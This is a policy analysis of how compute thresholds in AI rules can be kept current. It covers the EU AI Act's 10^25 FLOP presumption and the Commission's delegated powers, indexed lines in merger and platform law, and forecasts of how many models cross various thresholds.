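# Moving thresholds for AI rules: indexed, delegated and frontier-relative lines

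## Why a fixed line goes out of date, and five ways to move it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually place duties on only a few systems. Drafters pick these out with a threshold, or line, which is a value or description that makes the rule apply once a system reaches it. Sales tax works in the same way, as a business must register once its turnover passes a certain sum. If an AI system is above the threshold, its developer may have to notify a government, test the system for dangerous abilities or guard it against theft. Some proposed treaties would forbid building such a system at all.

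Inflation changes the real value of a fixed tax threshold by a few per cent in an ordinary year, while the quantities behind AI thresholds change several-fold a year. A threshold that covers only the most powerful systems when a parliament votes on it can cover a quite different set by the time the duties begin, so some laws and draft treaties now contain thresholds that can move.

### What training compute is, and why lawmakers count it

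These rules usually set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a model means showing it large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, to improve its performance. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 5,300 such chips would need ten weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In practice it takes longer,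 because chips seldom run at their peak speed.

Lawmakers would rather draw the line at what a model can do or the harm it might cause, but a developer can test for those only once the model exists, and the tests are hard. Training compute is a proxy for both. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on developers with money. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the line will generally end up with a weaker model.

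Heim and Koessler conclude that compute works well as a first filter but is a poor basis for final decisions. In their view, crossing the line should trigger notification and closer testing, and the safeguards required of the developer should then depend on the test results.

The proxy has been getting worse. Post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first large training run, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, Heim and Koessler report, yet fine-tuning, a common form of it, usually takes only around 1% as much compute as the first run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add two more causes: developers now train models on data that other models generate, and they let models compute for longer when answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 even took less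 training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company put its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks such figures.)

The GPT-5 case matters for any rule tied to "the frontier", because the term can mean either the most capable systems at a given time or the largest training runs, and the most capable systems may not come from the largest runs. A drafter has to choose between these meanings and decide whether unreleased systems count.

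### Two directions of drift

Training runs keep getting bigger, so more and more models pass any fixed compute threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects over 200 such models by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

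Better methods, by contrast, mean that the line would have to fall to keep covering the same capability. As researchers find better training techniques and data, algorithmic efficiency improves, which means that it takes less compute to reach a given capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter article by Anson Ho, compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer, smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A developer can therefore stay below a fixed line and still build a model with capabilities that once required crossing it.

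The two answers diverge quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a line starts at 10^25 FLOP and that, over the next three years, the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year.

- To keep its distance from the largest runs, the line must rise by 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91-fold, to roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP.
- To keep catching the same capability, it must fall by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold, to roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

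The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,500 (91 × 27). The gap widens 13.5-fold each year, which is the product of the two rates.

A line that stays at 10^25 covers models trained with only a small fraction of the compute of the largest runs, and also misses models with the capability that originally worried the legislature.

How a threshold should move depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues describe a choice between watching the first models to cross it, to learn what is coming, and holding every model with a certain capability to the same duties. They favour the first, and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They argue that every gain in efficiency makes it harder to use compute to track a fixed capability.

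Another reason to raise a line is that regulators can examine only so many models. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a fixed line also begins to cover smaller developers, who find the duties harder to meet. Experience may show that models of a certain size do little harm, or society may learn to defend itself against them. A falling line would give regulators many more models to examine. In the example, it ends up not far above 10^23 FLOP, a level that at least 324 models had probably passed by May 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

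Still, a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become harmless just because a stronger model has appeared. Raising the line above the older model's level releases its developer from the duties, which is defensible only if defences have improved in the meantime. Heim and Koessler say only that the right direction to move the line "is not obvious", and list the number and skill of malicious users as another factor to consider.

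### How fast the two rates really are

The upward rate in the example is close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 50 times the EU's figure. The data don't include runs that developers keep to themselves, so there may be larger ones.

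The rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls is much less certain. The threefold figure has had good support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of around three- to fourfold a year. But Ho, who co-authored one of the threefold estimates, now thinks that figure is too low. Ho's best guess, which also counts post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day. One calculation in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a rate of sixtyfold a year.

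The table shows what Ho's range does to the three-year example.

| Growth of largest runs, per year | Fall in compute for a given capability, per year | Rise needed after three years | Fall needed after three years | Gap between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (illustrative) | 3-fold (illustrative) | 91-fold | 27-fold | about 2,500 |
| 5-fold | 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 125-fold | 8-fold | 1,000 |
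| 5-fold | 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 125-fold | 1,000-fold | 125,000 |
| 5-fold | 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 125-fold | 125,000-fold | about 16 million |

The estimates vary for reasons that will not go away soon. Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them, and there is hardly any public data on post-training. There may not even be a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They tested the main innovations of the period and searched the literature for others, but at small scales could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. In one of their comparisons, which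 Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a formula that lowers a line by the same factor every year will probably lower it too far, because the efficiency gains it is supposed to offset are smaller at lower levels of compute.

The case for raising a line rests on a trend that outsiders can estimate to within a factor of about 1.5, while the case for lowering it rests on one they can hardly estimate. A formula that raises the line is therefore much easier to write than one that lowers it, whatever the merits of the two aims. In October 2026, GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on whether AI progress could come to accelerate itself, still named the rate of efficiency progress as its largest source of uncertainty and called for better data on frontier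 models.

A related trend is the falling cost of using AI, as opposed to training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score and more slowly later, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for real work. The 13-fold figure also reflects cheaper chips and stronger competition as well as better models, so it does not belong in a formula for training compute. It matters for the purpose of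 the line, because at that rate an ability that costs $1,000 to use when a legislature draws the line costs about $6 two years later, and many more people can then misuse it.

### Five ways to move a line

The simplest way to move a line is to pass new legislation. Parliament amends the act, or the parties to a treaty negotiate a new text. Everyone affected can see the change coming and argue about it, and those who vote for it are accountable for it. But legislation is slow. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and a bill takes two years to draft and pass, the largest runs will be 25 times bigger when it passes than when drafting began.

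With automatic indexing, a formula in the rule changes the threshold without a new decision. Erben and colleagues sketch two versions for compute. One keeps the line a factor of ten below the largest known training run. The other follows the growth trend across frontier models, so that a single outlier does not move the line. An indexed threshold adjusts quickly and is hard to lobby against, but the rule's drafters must decide in advance which direction it should move, and someone has to measure the formula's inputs.

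Delegated amendment lets another body, such as a ministry, an agency or a committee set up under a treaty, change the threshold. Such a body can weigh drift in both directions more easily than a formula can. Erben and colleagues suggest that the enforcing authority and technical experts review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how far efficiency has improved. In 2025 they thought the EU should raise its threshold tenfold. The quality of a delegated threshold depends on the body that revises it, which may be short of staff or too close to the companies it regulates.

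A drafter can also define the line relative to the frontier, for instance by placing duties on any model that matches the most advanced models of the day. The line then moves whenever somebody builds a better system, without a vote or a calculation. This can be awkward for a developer, because whether the rule covers its model depends on what competitors do, perhaps in secret. The rule also stops covering an older model as the frontier advances, even though that model is as capable as before.

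The remaining method sets the line at the measured performance of human experts on some task, such as finding flaws in software, and the rule applies to any system that does as well. Human skill changes slowly, unlike the frontier. The line stays at one level of capability even as the compute needed to reach it falls, whereas a compute threshold that is lowered over time can follow that level only by guesswork. The method requires expensive tests and agreement on which tasks and experts to use. It also requires a finished or nearly finished model to test, so it cannot give the early warning that a count of operations gives.

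The methods can be combined, and real rules often do combine them. The same questions apply to each:

- Which way does the line move? Some rules let it go only up or only down, and that choice usually reveals whether the aim is to follow the frontier or to hold on to a capability.
- Who moves it: a legislature, an agency, a treaty body, a formula, or in effect the developers themselves, by building stronger systems?
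- What must somebody measure? Training compute is easier to establish than capability, and public models are easier to study than secret ones.
- How much notice do developers get? A company plans a large training run well in advance, and needs to know which rules will apply when it ends.
- Who has agreed to the change? Citizens can vote out a parliament that moved a line badly. A state that ratified a treaty with one number in it may find itself bound by another.

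## The European Union's AI Act: a frontier-relative definition and a number the Commission can change

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a frontier-relative threshold with a delegated one. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that match the most advanced models of the day. Because that comparison is hard to make, the Act also sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute and makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for keeping it current. Since 2025, governments and experts have been asking the Commission to raise the number, but it apparently has not yet done so.

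### A definition and a presumption

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that puts a model capable of many different tasks on the EU market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

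A general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in the Act's sense, if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The frontier is therefore the most capable models, whatever their training compute. Unreleased models seem not to count, because Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or prototyping before release. On that reading, a laboratory's best internal model could be far ahead of every released model without changing which companies have to comply.

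This definition adjusts automatically as models improve, but providers can't easily apply it. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and the Act mentions benchmarks and indicators without fixing which tests count or how closely a model must match the most advanced ones. Article 51(2) therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can work out the training compute in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass this threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

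The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so the Act allows corrections for individual models. A provider whose model is above the number can argue under Article 52(2) that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below the number if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

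| Provision | What it does | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(64) | Defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models | The release of better models |
| Article 51(2) | Presumes those capabilities above 10^25 FLOP | A delegated act |
| Article 52(2) | Lets a provider contest the presumption for its own model | A decision on that model |
| Article 51(1)(b) | Lets the Commission add a model below the number | A decision on that model |

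The number at first roughly matched the definition. Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models of the time. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the threshold still covered every frontier model in July 2025. But it also covers a growing number of other models. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 50 times as much compute as the threshold. The Act presumes that a new model just above 10^25 FLOP is among the world's most advanced. It probably isn't, but its provider has to comply or persuade the Commission of that.

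New rules for counting compute can also change which models cross the threshold, even if the threshold itself stays the same. The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which can be interpreted in different ways. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model, adding them up gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest for now, though they recognise that a developer could hide compute that way. They also note that the two usual methods of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and the other from the model's size and data, can differ by up to a factor of two.

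### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology develops, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article's two examples of such developments are reasons to move the thresholds in opposite directions. Algorithmic improvement is a reason to lower a threshold that tracks a fixed capability, while more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise a threshold that tracks the frontier.

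The words "state of the art", read together with Article 3(64), remove much of this ambiguity. The Act targets models that match the current frontier rather than a past level of capability. If matching the best models takes more compute than it did in 2023, the 10^25 FLOP threshold should go up. Algorithmic progress would justify lowering it only if developers could match the current frontier with less compute than that.

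A delegated act lets the Commission supplement a law or change non-essential parts of it. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, provides the legal basis and requires the law itself to define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act does this in Article 97. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, restated parts of that article in July 2026. A change to the 10^25 figure would go as follows.

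1. The Commission must hold the power at the time. It has it for five years from 1 August 2024, and must report on the delegation at least nine months before they run out, which means by about November 2028. The power then renews itself for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, opposes this at least three months before the end.
2. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts, and can send experts of their own to the meetings. None of these experts has a veto.
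3. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
4. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. One objection is enough to stop the act, but neither institution can rewrite it. Under Article 290 an objection takes a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council. The act can take effect early if both say that they won't object.

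The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, by the same majorities. Delegated acts already in force stay valid, so a revocation would freeze the number at its latest value.

Article 290 reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the commissioner responsible for technology during the drafting of guidance under the Act, cites settled case law on the same point. Changing the number should be safe from legal challenge, because the Parliament and the Council expressly allowed it. But the Commission may not amend the definition in Article 3(64). A delegated act could raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If it set the threshold so high that no frontier model reached it, it would in effect cancel part of the definition, and the EU's courts might well annul the delegated act.

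The procedure is much quicker than new legislation, but the objection period alone lasts three to six months unless both institutions waive it. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in that time. The Commission therefore has to choose a number based on where it expects the frontier to be when the delegated act takes effect.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

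In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published the study by Erben and colleagues, who are outside experts. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues want the tenfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the present threshold would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

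Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they give priority to the regulator's limited capacity, which is a reason to raise it. They expect abilities that first appear in the largest models to become available at lower levels of compute, and would deal with these mainly by other regulatory means, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would also cover old models that used a lot of compute. They suggest the rule might need a further condition, such as a date of development, to exclude those models.

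The regulator's limited capacity is a practical reason for a higher line, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the models below that line are. If the regulator had twice the staff, the same argument would support a lower line. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. That is about two to four people per model if there are 10 to 20 models to examine, but with 200, each person would have five or six models.

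Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator could handle 25 models without changing the threshold.

The study also assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though it describes the measurements as highly uncertain. That assumption has since weakened, because Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could fail if efficiency outpaces compute, in which case the threshold might have to be lowered.

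The damage may be smaller than it looks for a threshold that only has to find the top 10 to 20 models, because the largest runs still tend to produce the strongest models when all developers become more efficient at the same rate. But the threshold can miss a strong model if one developer gets much further than the others with little compute, or uses little compute to improve an existing model after its main training run. Raising the threshold makes this more likely. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models in such cases, so the number "does not need to be perfect".

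The study makes two different proposals for keeping the threshold up to date. Its summary proposes reviews twice a year, which the Commission could combine with a formula tied to the largest known training run. A later chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body instead, because reviews at fixed dates may miss sudden advances and let companies time their announcements to influence the result. Continuous assessment would give developers less certainty, since they might suddenly find themselves covered. To help them plan, the study suggests that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold, as training runs typically last two to six months.

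Reviews every six months would also be awkward under Article 97, because if the Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, one change takes effect just as the next review is due. A single delegated act that replaced the number with a formula would avoid this overlap, but it is unclear whether the power to "amend the thresholds" allows that.

### Pressure for a higher number

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria by 2 August of that year, the day the rules for general-purpose models took effect. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that the same document called for a pause in new EU legislation. The two requests were compatible because a delegated act could ease the rules for some developers without reopening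 the Act.

By July 2025 Germany was pressing for a higher line too. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, both governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for these models, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. (Article 52(2) already gives providers a chance to contest it.)

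Independent experts who had worked on the risk-related parts of the code made a similar appeal that month. According to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), they urged the Commission both to raise the compute threshold and to dramatically increase the staff and resources of its AI Office.

The governments and the experts agreed on the direction of the change, but their reasons could lead to different thresholds. A threshold meant to spare European companies would depend on the size of those companies' models, while one meant to concentrate on the frontier would depend on the largest training runs anywhere in the world. If a European company built one of the world's most advanced models, the first aim would favour exempting it and the second would favour covering it.

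*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes the more basic objection that the Act's one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on the technique a company uses. Raising the threshold would not meet this objection. Wider use of the definition and of individual designations would partly meet it, because these can take account of capability and reach as well as compute.

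The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update to the threshold in September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that it wanted to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. It could change the threshold by delegated act, without the member states. Yet by April 2026 it had not committed to an update, even though the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months.

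The legislature could have changed the number itself in the Digital Omnibus, but did not. The final text of 8 July 2026 left Articles 3(64) and 51 unchanged and amended Article 97 mainly to cover new powers on other subjects. Enforcement began less than four weeks later with the 2023-era number still in the Act. No proposed or adopted delegated act to change it had come to light by early December 2026.

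### The case for waiting and the case for acting

The Commission had a reasonable case for waiting to raise the threshold in 2025. Forecasts of how many models would pass it were close to useless, while notifications from providers would give the Commission an actual count. The Commission had no enforcement powers yet, so a threshold that was too low did limited harm. An increase made under pressure from governments worried about their own companies might also have looked like a concession to industry.

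The safety argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP has held up better. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in spring 2026 could do roughly what would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of late 2023, two and a half years earlier. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the equivalent is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At either rate, models near the threshold are now considerably more capable than those that led the legislature to set it there. Raising it to 10^26 would mean that their providers no longer had to evaluate them or reduce their risks.

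It would also end automatic notification for these models. The Commission can designate a model below the line, but only if it knows the model exists and has some reason to suspect it. With a lower line, providers bring that information to the regulator. Setting the number too high is therefore the more serious error, because a dangerous model may reach the market before the regulator has looked at it. The opposite error creates unnecessary work for providers and officials, but a provider can at least contest its own case.

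The text of the Act counts against this, because Article 3(64) concerns models that match the most advanced, and a model trained with a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known run rarely does. A small evaluation unit has to spend time on every such model that stays above the threshold. If officials cope by quietly ignoring most of these models, providers can no longer tell from the threshold whether to expect scrutiny. Smaller developers still have to prepare for the full set of duties, because they can't count on the Commission not to enforce them.

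By late 2026, the legal case for raising the threshold is stronger than the case against. Article 51(3) requires that a change be necessary for the number to reflect the state of the art, and that condition appears to be met on any ordinary reading. The safety case is less clear. The legislature tied the strictest duties to the frontier, but some dangers arise at a fixed level of capability, even as the frontier moves. A sensible compromise would keep notification at 10^25 FLOP and start the heavier duties at a higher threshold. This is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter and tests to decide the rest. But the Act attaches notification and the heavier duties to the same classification, so separating them would probably require new legislation.

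### A duty without a deadline

Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts (the word is "shall", not "may"), but only "when necessary". The article does not set a date or interval for reviews, or a number of models that would trigger one. The Commission itself judges, in the first instance, whether an update is necessary.

EU law has a remedy for inaction. Under Article 265 TFEU, a member state or another EU institution can call on the Commission to act and, if the Commission has not defined its position within two months, bring a case before the EU's courts. After Sweden sued, the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. In that case, however, the legislature had set a deadline of 13 December 2013, which the Commission had missed.

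A government that sued over the AI Act could not cite a missed deadline. It would have to persuade the court that an update had become necessary, and judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on such technical questions. The Commission could reply that the two rates of progress support different changes to the number and that it is still studying them. Even if the government won, the Commission would only have to act, and it would still choose the number.

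In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws. They amended Article 97 in the same regulation but set no comparable deadline for delegated acts on the compute threshold.

The controls in Article 97 are of little help here because they guard against a Commission that does too much. The Parliament and the Council can block a new number or revoke the Commission's power to set one, but they cannot use the article to make the Commission propose one. If they revoked the power, any later update would need a full legislative procedure. They could force a change only by amending the Act, which normally requires a proposal from the Commission.

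As long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to adjust the Act's reach through decisions on individual models. It does this a little each time it accepts a provider's argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, or designates a model below it. These decisions can follow the frontier-relative definition quite closely, and they can take account of test results that compute figures do not reflect. But they do not go through the objection procedure in Article 97, and each settles only one case, so the next developer still has to plan around 10^25 FLOP.

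## Automatic indexing, from merger law to the largest training run

An indexed threshold would have spared the European Commission the decision it has been putting off, because a formula would adjust the threshold and nobody would have to judge whether a change is "necessary". Lawmakers in other fields have used such formulas for decades. Two examples, one American and one European, help to explain why a formula for training compute is harder to get right.

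### Two indexed lines already in law

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. Since Congress revised the law in 2000, two main lines, originally $50 million and $200 million, have determined which deals the rule covers. Deals above the upper line are generally covered regardless of the companies' size. Deals between the two lines are covered only if the companies' sales or assets are large enough. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*, a notice from January 2026, raised the lower line to $133.9 million and the upper line to $535.5 million.

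The formula uses gross national product (GNP), a measure of the income of a country's residents. Each year the FTC compares GNP for the latest fiscal year with GNP for the year to September 2003, and changes the lines by the same percentage. Under the U.S. Code, the Department of Commerce determines GNP and the FTC publishes the result by the end of January, so the FTC calculates the adjustment but doesn't choose its size. The lines can fall, though according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), they tend to rise every year except in recessions. They have grown by about 4.6% a year on average, slowly enough for a company negotiating a deal to guess next year's figure.

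The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, this threshold changes only once the population has changed by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The Commission must then adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to 10% of the current population, rounded to whole millions. The rule therefore fixes both when the Commission must act and what number it must choose, while the AI Act leaves both to the Commission's judgement.

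The 5% trigger avoids small yearly changes to the threshold. It amounts to roughly 22 million people. The population had grown by only 2.7 million since 2020, according to the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), so the threshold has never changed.

Both formulas depend on an official statistic that no regulated company controls. Companies can still dispute their own figures. Platforms publish their own user numbers, and the online retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act in court but lost in September 2025. A win for Zalando would not have changed the threshold of 45 million users for other platforms.

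### What each kind of line would catch

For AI, the closest equivalent is a threshold set a fixed distance below the largest training run so far, an idea the Joint Research Centre study also supports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed such a threshold and how many would exceed fixed ones. In its version, the regulator records the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Duties then apply to any model trained in that period that exceeds it or comes within one order of magnitude of it.

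Their forecast has four steps.

1. They project that the compute used for all AI work, including running models as well as training them, will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two rates. One is a forecast of 3.4-fold, based on chip supply and on the share of it that goes to AI. The other is 6.3-fold, the growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. They give the first three times as much weight, and call that choice subjective.
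2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assume that the largest run usually takes between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes by the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models of one size band received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth as large. They then draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out.

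Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

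A regulator could choose how far below the largest training run to set the threshold, based on how many models its staff can handle. A threshold half an order of magnitude below that run, or about a third of its compute, covers a median of 6 to 8 new models a year. At one and a half orders of magnitude below, the median is 20 to 24.

The gap between 165 models and 15 is smaller than it looks, because 165 is a running total and 15 is the number of new models in a single year. The median estimate of new models passing 10^25 FLOP in 2028 is about 48, which is the fairer comparison with 15. If models that met the moving line when they were trained kept their duties afterwards, the regulator would have about 60 to supervise by the end of 2028. That is still far fewer than 165, but the total would grow each year.

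The steadiness also comes largely from the method. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that models within one order of magnitude of that run take 90% of the compute, as in 2023, and average 40% of the largest run's size. There are then 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14, such models. The year's total compute cancels out, so the result is the same however fast that total grows.

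Real counts have varied more. In the historical data, 7 models came within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, Kumar and Manning used GPT-4o as the largest run, although it was smaller than the previous year's record, and their median count jumped to 31. When the largest run stops growing, the threshold stops rising, and more models from other developers exceed it.

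### How the forecast compares with the counts

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes only models that meet criteria such as being highly cited, expensive or widely used. Their medians are therefore probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest training runs. Some of their assumptions rest on as few as six yearly figures. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% range, but this was a fairly easy test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. The number of models a law covers would also differ from their estimates, since some models never reach the EU market and some companies modify other developers' models.

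The forecast for 10^25 FLOP has been close so far. Its median was 23 models by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24 by then. Epoch AI listed 33 by mid-2025, on track for the 45 forecast for the end of that year. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of 2025.

These counts are rough. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because models that compute for longer when answering may score well for reasons unrelated to their training compute.

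Epoch AI's own forecast, from May 2025, rises faster. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 80 a year later, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. It also projects 11 models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, with scenarios from 3 to 56. The figure of 11 is close to Kumar and Manning's median but much less certain, and 56 models a year would defeat the purpose of the formula.

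The growth rate in the first step still looks reasonable. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. For the lower of their two rates, Kumar and Manning assumed that the stock of computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and the share used for AI 1.5-fold. Replacing 2.25 with 2.5 gives a combined rate of about 3.75-fold a year, a little below their 4.1.

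### One run can move the line

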